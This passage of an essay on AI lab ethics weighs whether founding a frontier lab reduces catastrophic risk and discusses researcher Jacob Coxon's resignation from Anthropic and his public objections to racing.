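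He illustrates this with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A wicked old woman is being pulled out of a lake of fire by an onion, the only thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her to escape, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. If a lab would really cut the risk by 2 percentage points and its would-be founder stays out to keep his hands clean, other people suffer for it, with 160 million more deaths on average if the catastrophe is extinction.

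This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a leader should refuse to build whatever the consequences. It is much weaker if the expected gain is only a quarter of a point and a small error would reverse it, since the lab would then be creating risk for other people based on a guess. It also doesn't answer the complaints about joint harm, the premise and consent, because a leader can address most of those while he builds. He can work for a joint stop on published terms, admit his part in the race and accept public control. If he does none of this, he may be wronging the people he puts at risk even if he is right that the world is safer with his company in it.

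### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, the researcher whose resignation set off the public argument of September 2026, had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but his post accused that company too. Someone who cared mainly about money would have waited, so his departure is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

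Coxon's first reason for leaving was like George's. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Another researcher can take over his work, so his absence alone may change little. But he also published his reasons, unlike Rotblat, who agreed to hide his when he left Los Alamos. Glover thought a famous objector such as Bertrand Russell could make a great difference and an unknown one very little, and Coxon was unknown until his post went viral.

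He did not say that AI would be safer without Anthropic, though people have cited his resignation as a refutation of the company's reason for building. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* reproduces posts in which he describes its staff as believing that "no one else will act responsibly", so they must build AI themselves. He also doubts that the world is on track to prevent a global race, which is close to accepting the replacement premise. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

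He objects to what people conclude from the premise. He thinks that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps justify pushing ahead. He wrote that rushing to solve alignment should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and that a private company should not be the one to launch such a gamble. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions, which he thought might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

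Coxon could be right about all of this even if Anthropic's presence reduces the overall risk. Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon, conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he stayed at the company.
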